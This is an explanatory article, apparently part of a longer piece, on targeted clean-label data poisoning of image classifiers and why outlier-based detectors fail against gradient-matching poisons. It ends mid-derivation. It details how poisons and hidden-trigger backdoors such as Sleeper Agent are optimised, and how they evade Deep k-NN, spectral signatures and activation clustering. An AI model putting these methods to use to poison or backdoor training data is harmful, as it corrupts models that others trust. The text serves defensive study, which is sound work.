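# Why outlier detection misses optimised data poisons, and defences that use how the poisons are made

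## Poisoned training data and the detectors that look for outliers

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker intends. Some attacks lower the model's overall accuracy, which its owners notice when they test it. Targeted attacks leave overall accuracy intact and change the model's answer on one input the attacker chose in advance. Most research on targeted attacks concerns image classifiers.

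An image classifier is a function that takes in pixels and outputs a score for each class, using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong those scores are for an image with a known label. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of images, works out how the loss would change if each parameter grew slightly, and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that reduces the loss. The list of those rates of change is the gradient. Each image has its own gradient, called the per-example gradient, and the program uses the average over the batch to determine the step. A training image therefore affects the finished model only through the gradients it contributes.

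The last layer of such a network is usually linear. The earlier layers turn an image's pixels into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the image's features, and the last layer draws flat boundaries between classes in that feature space. After training, images of one class tend to have features that lie close together. Most early detectors of poisoned data depend on this clustering.

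### What the attacker may change

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the threat with a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The image of that bag is the target, and "safe" is the adversarial label. The attacker cannot modify the system or the target image, but can slightly alter a small share of the training images, called the budget. A human who checks every training image sees nothing wrong, because each altered image still looks like what its label says. Such an image is called a clean-label poison, and the original image is its base example. The trained system scores normally on its validation data and goes into service, and nobody sees an error until the bag arrives.

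The attacker's knowledge is also limited. In the first version that Geiping and colleagues consider, the attacker knows the type of network, but not its random starting parameters, the order of the training batches or the random crops and flips that the trainer applies to the images. The attacker doesn't need inside access either. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that leaving the images on the web for a data-collecting bot to pick up may be enough.

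An attacker who could change labels could simply insert the target with the wrong label, and a large network would memorise it. The clean-label condition rules this out. It also distinguishes these attacks from the more familiar backdoor attack, in which the poisons carry a visible trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and the attacker must later add the same trigger to the test image. Two of the four detectors below come from research on backdoors with false labels, which affects what their results can show.

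The attacker's task has two levels. Write L(x, y; θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on image x with label y, t for the target, a for the adversarial label, and Δᵢ for the change to training image i. The attacker chooses the changes so as to

minimise L(t, a; θ*), where θ* minimises the average of L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over all N training images.

All but the chosen few Δᵢ are zero, and no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation bound. The outer line is the attacker's goal, which is for the trained model to give the target the adversarial label. The inner line is ordinary training by someone unaware of the attack. The problem is hard because θ* depends on every Δᵢ through an entire training run. To work out how one pixel should change, the attacker would have to differentiate through every step of that run, which is infeasible for a deep network. Practical attacks therefore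 replace the outer goal with one that is easier to compute and tends to produce the same result. One family makes poisons that imitate the target's features, and another, gradient matching, makes poisons that imitate a training gradient.

### The usual test

For some years, researchers tested each new attack under its own experimental conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that results were highly sensitive to those conditions and set up a common benchmark. Most results in this field now come from something close to that benchmark.

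The data are usually CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frogs, ships and aeroplanes. The training set has 50,000 of these, 5,000 per class. The attacker may alter 500 training images, a budget of 1%, with ε set to 8 or 16 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values (about 3% or 6% of the range). The model is often ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. A trial succeeds only if the model gives the target the adversarial label. The benchmark averages over 100 trials, each with its own target.

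Geiping and colleagues draw all their base examples from the class that bears the adversarial label. The 500 poisons are therefore 1% of the training set but 10% of that class. Most detectors examine the data class by class, so the relevant share is 10%.

How well an attack works also depends on whether the victim trained from scratch or used transfer learning. An attack that never fails in one of these settings can be nearly useless in the other. Training from scratch starts from random parameters and fits the whole network to the poisoned data. Transfer learning starts from a network already trained on other data and adapts it, often by refitting only the last layer.

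### Poisons that imitate the target's features

Feature collision, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, belongs to transfer learning. Let f(x) be the features of image x in the pre-trained network, t the target and b a base example. The attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The left-hand term pulls the image towards the target in feature space, the right-hand term keeps its pixels near the base example, and β sets the balance. The result might look like a dog and carry the label "dog" while its features nearly match those of a particular fish image. When the victim refits the last layer, the boundary must move to put the poisoned image on the dog side, and this puts the nearby fish on that side too.

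Shafahi and colleagues attacked a dog-or-fish classifier built on the frozen features of InceptionV3, an image network that yields 2,048 features per image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different target image, and a single poison among about 1,800 training images was enough to get the target misclassified every time. Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, and the decision boundary turned by 23 degrees. They note that the task favoured the attack, because the last layer had more weights than there were training images and so could fit any poison.

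Once all the layers could change, the single poison stopped working. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's stayed where they were. The attackers then used about 50 poisons and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity, so that the network could not easily separate the target from the poisons. With these changes, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time for one pair of classes.

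Feature collision can also fail because an image that collides with the target in the attacker's network may not do so in the victim's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this with the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it. Any linear classifier that gives all the poisons the same label must also give that label to every point inside the shape they span. But the optimisation's objective is already met once the target is just inside this shape, so the target tends to end up near the edge and may fall outside in a slightly different network.

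Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed this by aiming for the middle. With m poisons x₁ … xₘ, the attacker minimises

‖f(t) − (1/m) Σ f(xⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²,

averaged over several stand-in networks, with every pixel change under the bound. Only the average of the poisons' features has to match the target. Individual poisons can lie some way off, which turns out to matter for detection. The change also did away with the slowest part of the computation, and a full run against frozen features took 47 minutes where the convex polytope attack took 1,002.

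Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope carry over poorly to training from scratch on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues tested both objectives in their own attack code against a ResNet-18, with the 1% budget and ε of 16. Feature collision succeeded in 1.25% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 3.75%. The features that the poisons imitate do not exist when training starts and keep changing until it ends. The same objectives did better against a shallow six-layer network with ε of 32, succeeding in 52.5% and 78.75% of trials respectively. Aghakhani and colleagues also cite a 44% success rate for Bullseye Polytope against a network trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a set of somewhat larger images.

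### Distance from the class and disagreement with the neighbours

A poisoned image labelled as a dog may have features that resemble a fish's. Yaseen, Aadil and Sargsyan (2020), in *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss*, state the general premise that poisons lie far from their labelled class in feature space. They trained a network so that each class's features followed a Gaussian distribution, then discarded images that were improbable under the distribution for their label. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, observe that the premise is sound for feature collision and the polytope attacks, because these attacks explicitly push the poisons away from their class. It holds less reliably for gradient matching.

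The simplest detector built on this premise measures each image's distance to its class centroid. For each label, the defender averages the features f(x) of all images that carry it to get the centroid c, computes each image's distance ‖f(x) − c‖, and removes a fixed fraction of the images, starting with the farthest. The method assumes that the clean class forms a compact cloud with the poisons on its outskirts, and that there are too few poisons to shift the centroid much. The defender has to guess the fraction, and the same fraction is removed from every class, including the nine that hold no poisons.

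Deep k-NN uses the labels of nearby images instead. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as the first defence made for clean-label poisons. For each training image, the defender finds the k images with the closest features and the most common label among them. The defender removes the image if its own label differs, without using a graded score. A poison that looks like a dog but has the features of a fish will have fish for neighbours, so its dog label won't match theirs and it will be removed.

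However, the poisons for one target lie close together, so they are also each other's neighbours. If k is small, most of a poison's nearest neighbours may be other poisons with the same label, so it may pass the check. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend a k of more than twice the number of poisons, so that poisons cannot form a majority in any neighbourhood. A defender does not know that number, but a large k did little harm in their experiments, and they settled on one to two times the size of a class. The standard test has 500 poisons, so k should be above 1,000, and the recommended range is 5,000 to 10,000.

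They tested it on CIFAR-10 against 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons and 102 sets of five convex-polytope poisons, all of which had succeeded against an undefended model. The one-class SVM in the table below is a general-purpose outlier detector that draws a boundary around each class.

| Detector | Feature-collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Convex-polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed |
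|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Centroid distance | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |

Deep k-NN found over 99% of the poisons from both attacks, and no attack succeeded after the filtering. Centroid distance did poorly against feature collision partly because of its settings. Cutting 1% of a class of about 5,000 removes about 50 images, which was also the number of poisons, so only a perfect ranking could have caught them all. Against the polytope poisons, the cut was proportionally much larger and the ranking was almost perfect.

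The defender computed the features with a network trained only on clean data, where the poisons sit next to the target, as the attacker intended. Shafahi and colleagues had already seen that a poison moves back to its own class once the whole network trains on it. Someone who trains from scratch on a suspect dataset has no clean network for computing features, and the features available after training may no longer show the disagreement that Deep k-NN counts. Peri and colleagues wrote that their defence exploits the clustering seen in these two attacks and may be less effective where that clustering is absent.

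Even against attacks whose poisons do cluster, detection depends heavily on the number of poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues tried both detectors on Bullseye Polytope in a small transfer-learning task with 50 images per class. With five poisons, Deep k-NN stopped every attack at k = 10. With ten poisons, the same k left a success rate of 26.5%, and reducing it to 0.25% took k = 22, close to the rule of setting k to twice the number of poisons. Centroid distance did worse, since it had to discard 10% of each class to stop five poisons and 20% to stop ten. With 25 poisons, half the images in the class were poisons and they no longer lay at its edges. Discarding 40% of the data then lowered the success rate only from 75% to 70%, because the cuts removed clean images and gave the poisons more weight in training.

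Deep k-NN has a similar limit on the other side of the boundary. It needs enough clean images of the target's true class to outvote the poisons around the target. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons pass once they outnumber that class. They also used some pictures of flowers as targets, in a dataset with no flower class. With k set to 50, the attack still worked 66% of the time, because there was no single rival class around the flower to outvote the poisons.

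### The direction in which a class spreads most

The remaining two detectors date from late 2018 and were meant for backdoors. Both look at the features of the network trained on the suspect data, and neither needs a clean network or trusted images. Training on the suspect data would be a drawback for Deep k-NN, but these detectors depend on it, because training is supposed to make the poisons visible. A trigger is a very reliable clue to the false label, so the network learns to respond to it strongly, and the features of images with the trigger move away from those of the rest of their class.

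Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for this drift along a single direction. The defender

1. trains the network on the whole dataset, poisons included;
2. takes the features of all images with a given label and subtracts their average from each;
3. stacks these centred features into a matrix and computes its top singular vector v, the direction along which the class varies most;
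4. gives each image the score ((f(x) − average) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v alone;
5. removes the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons thought possible, does the same for every other label, and trains again from scratch.

The method relies on the poisons, as a group, being far enough from the clean images to be the main source of variation in the class. Otherwise, v reflects some natural difference, perhaps between sitting and standing cats, and unusual clean images get the highest scores. The method can also remove many clean images. A defender who allows for 500 poisons and does not know which class holds them will remove 750 images from each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or 7,500 in total, of which at least 7,000 are clean.

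The choice of direction matters. Tran and colleagues also tried the length of the feature vector and its projection on a random direction, but the poisons overlapped heavily with the clean images on both measures. Their method also failed on raw pixels.

How far apart must the two groups be? Suppose that a share p of a class is poison, that the clean images' features have mean μ and the poisons' features mean μ′, and that neither group has variance above σ² in any direction. Tran and colleagues call the groups spectrally separable if some threshold on the projection puts less than a share p of the clean images above it and less than a share p of the poisons below it. Their lemma states that this holds whenever

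‖μ − μ′‖² ≥ 6σ²/p.

For 500 poisons in a class of 5,000, p is 0.1, so the squared gap must reach 60σ² and the gap itself √60 σ, or about 7.7 standard deviations. For 50 poisons in the same class, the gap must reach about 24.5 standard deviations. Here σ is the standard deviation along the direction in which the class varies most, so it is already a large unit.

Tran and colleagues call their constants, including the 6, "somewhat arbitrary", and in the version for a finite sample of images they use 10 instead, which makes the gap exactly 10 standard deviations. Such numbers come from the proof's use of Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that no more than 10% of any distribution can lie over 3.2 standard deviations from its mean. The threshold lies between the clean and poison means and must be that far from each, so the means must be 6.3 standard deviations apart. The score measures distance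 from the average of the whole class, which the poisons shift towards their own mean, and this raises the required gap to 7.9. The direction v also does not point exactly from one mean to the other, and allowing for that raises the gap to about 8.6. The published proof drops the shift in the average partway through, so its 7.7 is a little low for a share of 10%.

A guarantee therefore requires a gap of somewhere between eight and ten standard deviations, and even then it is fairly weak, because up to 50 of the 500 poisons could stay in the data. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, since Chebyshev's inequality covers the worst possible distribution and real features are seldom that bad. A rougher calculation gives a better idea of where the method might start to work. The poisons add p(1 − p) times the squared gap to the variance of the class along the line between the two means.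 With p at 0.1, this addition exceeds the largest natural variance once the gap is more than about 3.3 standard deviations. Beyond that point v should turn towards the poisons, though the calculation doesn't show how many the method will find.

The backdoors that Tran and colleagues studied seem to fall in between. They published the shift in the class mean and the top singular values for two attacks, one with aeroplanes labelled as birds and one with cars labelled as cats, each with about 500 poisons added to 5,000 clean images. If those values are the singular values of the centred feature matrix, the gaps are roughly 4.0 and 5.6 standard deviations. That is well short of the guarantee, but detection was still excellent. At most seven of the 500 poisons survived in any run on birds or cats at that share, and the backdoor almost disappeared after retraining. Detection was less consistent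 with 250 poisons, as the dependence on p would suggest. In one bird experiment 57 of the 250 remained, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same method to models of program code. The backdoors it studies reach a 100% success rate with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Two clusters under one label

Activation clustering starts from a similar idea. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a backdoored network classifies a real speed-limit sign as a speed limit because it detects the features of a speed-limit sign, but classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The activations behind the two classifications should therefore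 differ.

The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the activations of the last hidden layer and groups them by label. Because distance is a poor measure of similarity in high dimensions, the defender then reduces each activation vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources in mixed signals. Finally, the defender uses k-means to split each class into two clusters.

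K-means returns two groups whether or not a class contains poison, so the defender must still decide whether the split indicates poison. Chen and colleagues offer several scores. Relative size takes the least computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30 in their tests, while a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data, but its values for clean and poisoned classes were close, and in one case equal. In the most reliable test, which also took the most computation, the defender trains a new network without one of the clusters and uses it to classify the images left out. The network mostly gives clean images the label they already had and poisoned images the label of their true class.

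On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisons from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clusters of raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a nonsense signature at the end of the text. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when Chen and colleagues merged several digits into one class to make the class more varied.

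They thought it worked because each poison in these tests is an image of one class labelled as another. The network still has to tell the two classes apart in all the clean data, so the poison's activations stay close to those of its true class. A clean-label poison, such as an image that shows a dog and is labelled as a dog, has no other class for its activations to resemble in this way.

### How far the record reaches

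By 2020, several detectors that needed little compute had achieved near-perfect scores on two kinds of poison: mislabelled images with a trigger, and images made to lie close to the target in the feature space of a network that the attacker could largely predict. The way both kinds are made almost guarantees that they leave a detectable trace in feature space. The detectors soon became less effective as new attacks reduced that trace.

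Some of the evidence for this comes from backdoor attacks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activation clustering separates poisons poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests spectral signatures against correctly labelled poisons that do not show the trigger. The test made detection easier by revealing which class held the poisons. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisons, and the detector could flag 135. It flagged none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, and about half of them at best. The paper's explanation is that the poisons' features lay too close to those of the clean images, which would mean that the gap required by the separation condition was missing.

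De Gaspari and colleagues later compared detectors against the attacks that imitate features in transfer learning. They poisoned 14% of a 500-image dataset and counted only poisons that had succeeded without a defence. The older detectors still did well against feature collision, which got past Deep k-NN in 8.4% of attacks and spectral signatures in 2.9%. Bullseye Polytope got past them in 66% and 55% of attacks, and spectral signatures discarded so much clean data that test accuracy fell from about 90% to 67%. Poisoning 14% of the data is a harsh test because the 70 poisons outnumber the 50 clean images of the target's class, a situation in which Aghakhani and colleagues had found that Deep k-NN fails. But the number of poisons alone cannot explain the result, because it was the same for feature collision. The difference probably comes from the attacks' objectives. Feature collision drives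 every poison onto the target, deep inside a foreign class, while Bullseye Polytope requires only that their average land there.

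## How gradient matching builds a poison

An attacker who could add the target image to the training set under the adversarial label would not need to optimise a poison, because the image's gradient would push the parameters towards the wrong answer each time it appeared in a batch. The clean-label condition rules out that mislabelled image, but correctly labelled images that produce the same gradient would have the same effect. Geiping and colleagues based their attack, gradient matching, on this substitution.

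Write g_t for the gradient that the mislabelled target would contribute, ∇L(t, a; θ), and gᵢ for the gradient of poison i under its own correct label, ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ). With P poisons, the attacker would like to have

g_t ≈ (1/P) Σ gᵢ

at every parameter vector θ that the victim's training passes through. No fixed set of images can manage this, because gradients are much longer at some stages of training than at others. Geiping and colleagues therefore gave up on matching the length and kept the direction. Their attacker chooses the changes Δᵢ so as to minimise

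B = 1 − (g_t · Σ gᵢ) / (‖g_t‖ ‖Σ gᵢ‖).

The dot product in the numerator is large when both vectors move the same parameters the same way. Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. B is therefore 0 for a perfect match. Whenever B is below 1, a very short gradient descent step on the poisons' loss also lowers the loss on the target with the adversarial label.

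Geiping and colleagues generally got better results by minimising the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their length, than by minimising the squared distance. On ResNet-18, switching to squared distance lowered the success rate from 91% to 61%. Squared distance did better only in very narrow networks.

Feature collision also matches gradients, at least in the last layer. At given parameters, the gradient for that layer's weights depends only on an image's features and label. A poison with the target's features and the adversarial label therefore has exactly the last-layer gradient that the target would have with that label. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes a similar point about Bullseye Polytope, which increases gradient alignment as a by-product of matching features. Gradient matching extends the match to the parameters of every layer, all of which change when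 the victim trains from scratch, and does not require the features to match.

### Making the poisons

The attacker starts with an ordinary network trained on clean data and holds its parameters fixed, which makes g_t a constant. The attacker then adds a random change within the perturbation bound to each base example. At each step, the attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect B, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and cuts any change that exceeds ε back to ε. This calculation takes a derivative of a derivative, because the gᵢ are already derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and the attacker needs to know how they change with the pixels. The standard version takes 250 steps. With 50, success fell from 91% to 40%.

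A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions may stop working when the victim randomly crops and flips the images. The attacker applies similar random transformations while optimising, so that the changes work on average over all of them. Poisons made without this step succeeded in every trial against victims who did not transform their images, but in only 32.5% of trials against victims who did. Poisons made with it succeeded in 91.25% of trials against victims who transformed their images. The attacker also runs the optimisation from eight random starting points and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B. The attacker never has to train a victim model to see whether the poisons work.

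An earlier attack, *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), approached the two-level problem more directly. It simulated two steps of the victim's training with the poisons included, then differentiated the target's adversarial loss back through both steps to the poisons' pixels. It averaged the resulting gradients over 24 networks at different stages of training, and restarted each network from new random parameters once it had trained for long enough. MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the network and the pair of classes, while feature collision never succeeded.

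MetaPoison's drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Geiping and colleagues put this at the equivalent of almost 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, compared with around one for gradient matching. An epoch is one pass through the training set. MetaPoison is still practical on CIFAR-10, where Huang and colleagues needed about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU) to make 500 poisons. For ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU-days. Their own attack took under four GPU-hours.

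Both attacks avoid differentiating through a complete training run, but that calculation is no longer out of reach. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute exact gradients through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters, by recomputing the run's intermediate states instead of storing them all. Their poisoning attack cut a model's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, while the best previous attack had cut it only to 91%, but theirs was not targeted. It is unclear how much exact gradients would help a targeted attacker, because the method replays one run with its random choices fixed, and the attacker does not know the victim's random choices. Huang and colleagues had already found that poisons tuned to a single network fit it too closely and failed on others.

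### Many weak contributions

The formula for B sums the poisons' gradients before taking the cosine, so the attack constrains their total but leaves each individual gradient fairly free. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much freedom this can give.

Suppose 500 poisons each have a gradient of length 1 whose cosine with the target's gradient, g_t, is only 0.1, which is an angle of about 84 degrees. Suppose also that the components of these gradients perpendicular to g_t are perpendicular to one another. The components along g_t add up to 500 × 0.1 = 50, while the perpendicular components combine by Pythagoras' theorem to a length of √(500 × 0.99) ≈ 22.2. The sum of the gradients then has length √(50² + 22.2²) ≈ 54.7, and its cosine with g_t is 50/54.7 ≈ 0.91. The sum is therefore about 24 degrees from g_t, even though each gradient is nearly perpendicular to it. With 50 such poisons,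 the cosine would be 0.58.

So no single poison has to resemble the target in its pixels, features or even gradient. A defender who examined the 500 images one at a time would find only a faint tendency in each.

In real data, images of one class have partly similar gradients, and the shared part adds up just as the useful part does. If the leftovers in the example had a cosine of 0.1 with one another, the total's cosine with g_t would drop from 0.91 to about 0.30. But the attacker optimises the total directly, which can also make the leftovers partly cancel.

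Some experiments fit this picture of a collective effect. Geiping and colleagues randomly deleted part of the victim's ImageNet training data, poisons included. The attack still worked in all five runs with half the data gone and in three of five with 70% gone. Huang and colleagues found that 500 poisons drawn at random from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 made as a separate set. They also plotted the features of MetaPoison's poisons in a fine-tuning attack. The target crossed the class boundary once the victim had trained on the poisons, even though the poisons lay neither on top of the target nor among the images of its class.

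The poisons can also come from classes other than the one with the adversarial label. When Huang and colleagues spread them over all ten classes of CIFAR-10, altering 10% of the data in total, the model gave the target the intended wrong label in 40% to 50% of trials.

Hitting several targets at once is harder for the attacker, because the poisons' gradients add up to a single total that has only one direction. With the budget held at 1%, Geiping and colleagues' success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. Raising the budget to 4% brought the rate for four targets up to 65%.

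### Why ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss

The victim never computes g_t and only tries to fit the training data. Geiping and colleagues give conditions under which fitting that data is provably enough for the attacker.

Let G be the gradient of the whole training loss, clean images and poisons together, let α be the step size, and let γ be the angle between G and g_t. One step of training takes the parameters from θ to θ − αG. Write L_adv for the loss on the target with the adversarial label, and suppose that its gradient changes by at most C times the distance the parameters move. A standard inequality then gives

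L_adv(θ − αG) ≤ L_adv(θ) − α ‖G‖ ‖g_t‖ cos γ + α² C ‖G‖².

The term with cos γ is the fall in the adversarial loss that its slope at θ predicts. The last term allows for the slope changing along the way. Because the last term contains α² and the other only α, the predicted fall wins when the steps are short enough. The adversarial loss goes down whenever

α C < cos γ · ‖g_t‖ / ‖G‖.

(The published proposition inverts the ratio of lengths, but the proof has it as given here.) As long as the cosine is positive and the steps are short enough, each step the victim takes to fit the training data also helps the attacker.

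Each step needs to have only a small effect. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, two simulated steps on MetaPoison's poisons lowered the target's loss but, on average, never enough to get the target misclassified. Victims trained to the end on the same poisons did misclassify it, because the small effects accumulated.

In the second half of the proposition, if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some step onwards, the gradient of the adversarial loss is supposed to shrink to zero, so that training ends at a stationary point of the attacker's objective. The adversarial loss can still be high at such a point. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the victim's steps stay about as large as the condition permits. In ordinary training, G shrinks as the network fits its data, so the parameters move less and less and may stop before they reach a stationary point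 of the adversarial loss. The first half of the proposition explains why alignment helps the attacker, but neither half guarantees that the target is misclassified.

The proposition and the attack also concern different gradients. The attacker aligns the total gradient of the poisons with g_t, but the proposition is about G, which includes the gradients of 99 clean images for every poison. For most of a clean training run, the clean images push the target away from the adversarial label, and the poisons have to outweigh that push.

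### Whether the alignment lasts

Geiping and colleagues consider their strongest assumption to be that the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training. The attacker optimises the poisons at a single parameter vector from a different network, whereas the victim starts from random parameters and passes through thousands of parameter vectors.

Without a perturbation bound, the attacker could turn the poison into the target itself, and its gradient would then match g_t at every parameter vector. A bounded change might keep some of that generality, but this theoretical argument doesn't establish how much, so it has to be measured experimentally.

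To test it, they trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data and computed the cosine between g_t and the gradient of every batch, averaged over each epoch. Early in training the average was positive for both networks. It then turned negative for the clean network and stayed positive to the end for the poisoned one. This is good evidence that the poisons keep their effect far from the parameters at which the attacker made them, but it does not show that the proposition's condition holds, because that condition concerns individual steps. With a budget of 1%, a batch of 128 images contains 1.3 poisons on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none. The cosine may therefore be negative at many single steps even when the epoch average is positive.

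The attacker's network doesn't have to be fully trained. With ε at 16, poisons made on a network trained for only 20 epochs could already work well, but with ε at 8, training the network for longer kept improving them.

A later attack shows that the transfer to new parameters is still incomplete. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used the same cosine objective to plant a backdoor. The attacker wants any image from a chosen class to receive the adversarial label once it carries a small coloured patch. The trigger counts as hidden because the poisons carry correct labels and no patch. The objective changes only in g_t, which becomes the average gradient of many patched images under the adversarial label.

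Souri and colleagues suspected that poisons made on a clean network fit that network too closely, since training on the poisons changes the victim's parameters. They therefore retrained the attacker's network on the poisoned data four times during the optimisation. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and ε of 16, the success rate was 63% when they only chose base examples with large gradients, 85% when they also retrained, and 34% when they did neither. The cosine between the poisons' gradient and g_t during the victim's training was much higher with both techniques than with neither. Alignment during the victim's training thus rises with success, and optimising at a single clean parameter vector misses much of the alignment that could be achieved.

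He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, tackle the same weakness without retraining. They look for the small change to the parameters that most increases the adversarial loss, and compute g_t at the changed parameters instead of the original ones. The resulting poisons should still work if the victim's network ends up with parameters less favourable to the attack. The sharpness in the title is that of the attacker's loss with respect to the parameters. He, Xu and colleagues report that this method strengthens gradient matching, including when the victim uses a different type of network.

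### Success rates

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 covers ten targets, each with eight newly trained ResNet-18 victims. With a budget of 1% and ε of 16, gradient matching succeeded against 90% of the 80 victims, while feature collision succeeded against one victim and Bullseye Polytope against three. These three attacks used the same code, augmentation and bounds, so the difference in success comes from their objectives. MetaPoison, run with its own code, succeeded against 42.5% of victims.

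Ten targets is a small sample. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, reran gradient matching in 900 attacks on images of aeroplanes and got an average of 79%, with wide variation between targets.

The common benchmark is harder because it halves ε to 8. It also tests poisons made on a ResNet-18 against two other types of network, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11. Each figure below is the success rate over 100 trials.

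| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, made on one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, made on four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Gradient matching, made on two networks of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poisons made on ResNet-18 transferred well to MobileNet-V2, which has a similar design, but poorly to VGG11. Adding VGG11 to the attacker's set of networks raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%, but an attacker who does that has already guessed the victim's type of network. In a stricter test by Souri and colleagues, using Sleeper Agent at ε = 16, poisons made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time against the other two types, while poisons made on a mixture of networks that excluded the victim's type averaged 54%. An attack is therefore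 much less effective when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, but making the poisons on several types of network recovers some of the loss.

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues made their poisons using publicly available networks, then trained new victim networks from scratch. With an ε of 8 and a budget of 0.05%, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18 in a test of ten targets with one victim each. Sleeper Agent, which has to work on a whole class of patched images, reached 44% with the same budget and an ε of 16.

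These budgets are smaller than the 1% usual on CIFAR-10, but they can alter a larger share of the poisoned class. The poisons all come from one class, and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes holds only about 0.1% of the images. A budget of 0.05% therefore alters roughly half of that class, while a 1% budget on CIFAR-10 alters a tenth. Anyone who inspects the ImageNet data class by class may find that clean images are no longer the majority in the poisoned class.

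Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its design. They set ε to 32 and tried one target. The adversarial label was among the model's top five answers in all five runs and was its first answer in one. The attack partly succeeded against a system the attackers knew almost nothing about, but one target is too few to estimate a success rate.

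Later papers still use the attack as a reference point. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) calls gradient alignment the "current gold standard" for clean-label poisoning. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned data, includes gradient matching among its three representative clean-label attacks.

The victim's usual checks don't reveal the poisoning. In Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, validation accuracy was about 92.2% for clean models and 92.1% for poisoned ones, a difference too small to notice without a clean model for comparison. An outlier filter identified the poisons little better than random guessing, and adding noise to the training gradients stopped the attack only when it also greatly reduced accuracy.

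## Why gradient-aligned poisons do not stand out in feature space

Outlier detectors check where an image's features lie, while gradient matching controls the gradient the image produces. That gradient depends on both the features and the network's error on the image. In a classifier's last layer, a short derivation separates these two influences exactly.

### Two factors in the last-layer gradient

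Let h be an image's features and W the last layer's weights, with one row per class. The product Wh gives a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. Write y for the label as a vector, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The error vector is r = p − y. With the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, the gradient for the weight that connects feature j to class k is

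rₖ hⱼ.

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives this formula. The whole last-layer gradient is therefore the outer product of r and h, a matrix in which each entry is one component of the error vector r times one feature in h.

Now take a second image with error vector r′ and features h′. The dot product of the two gradients is

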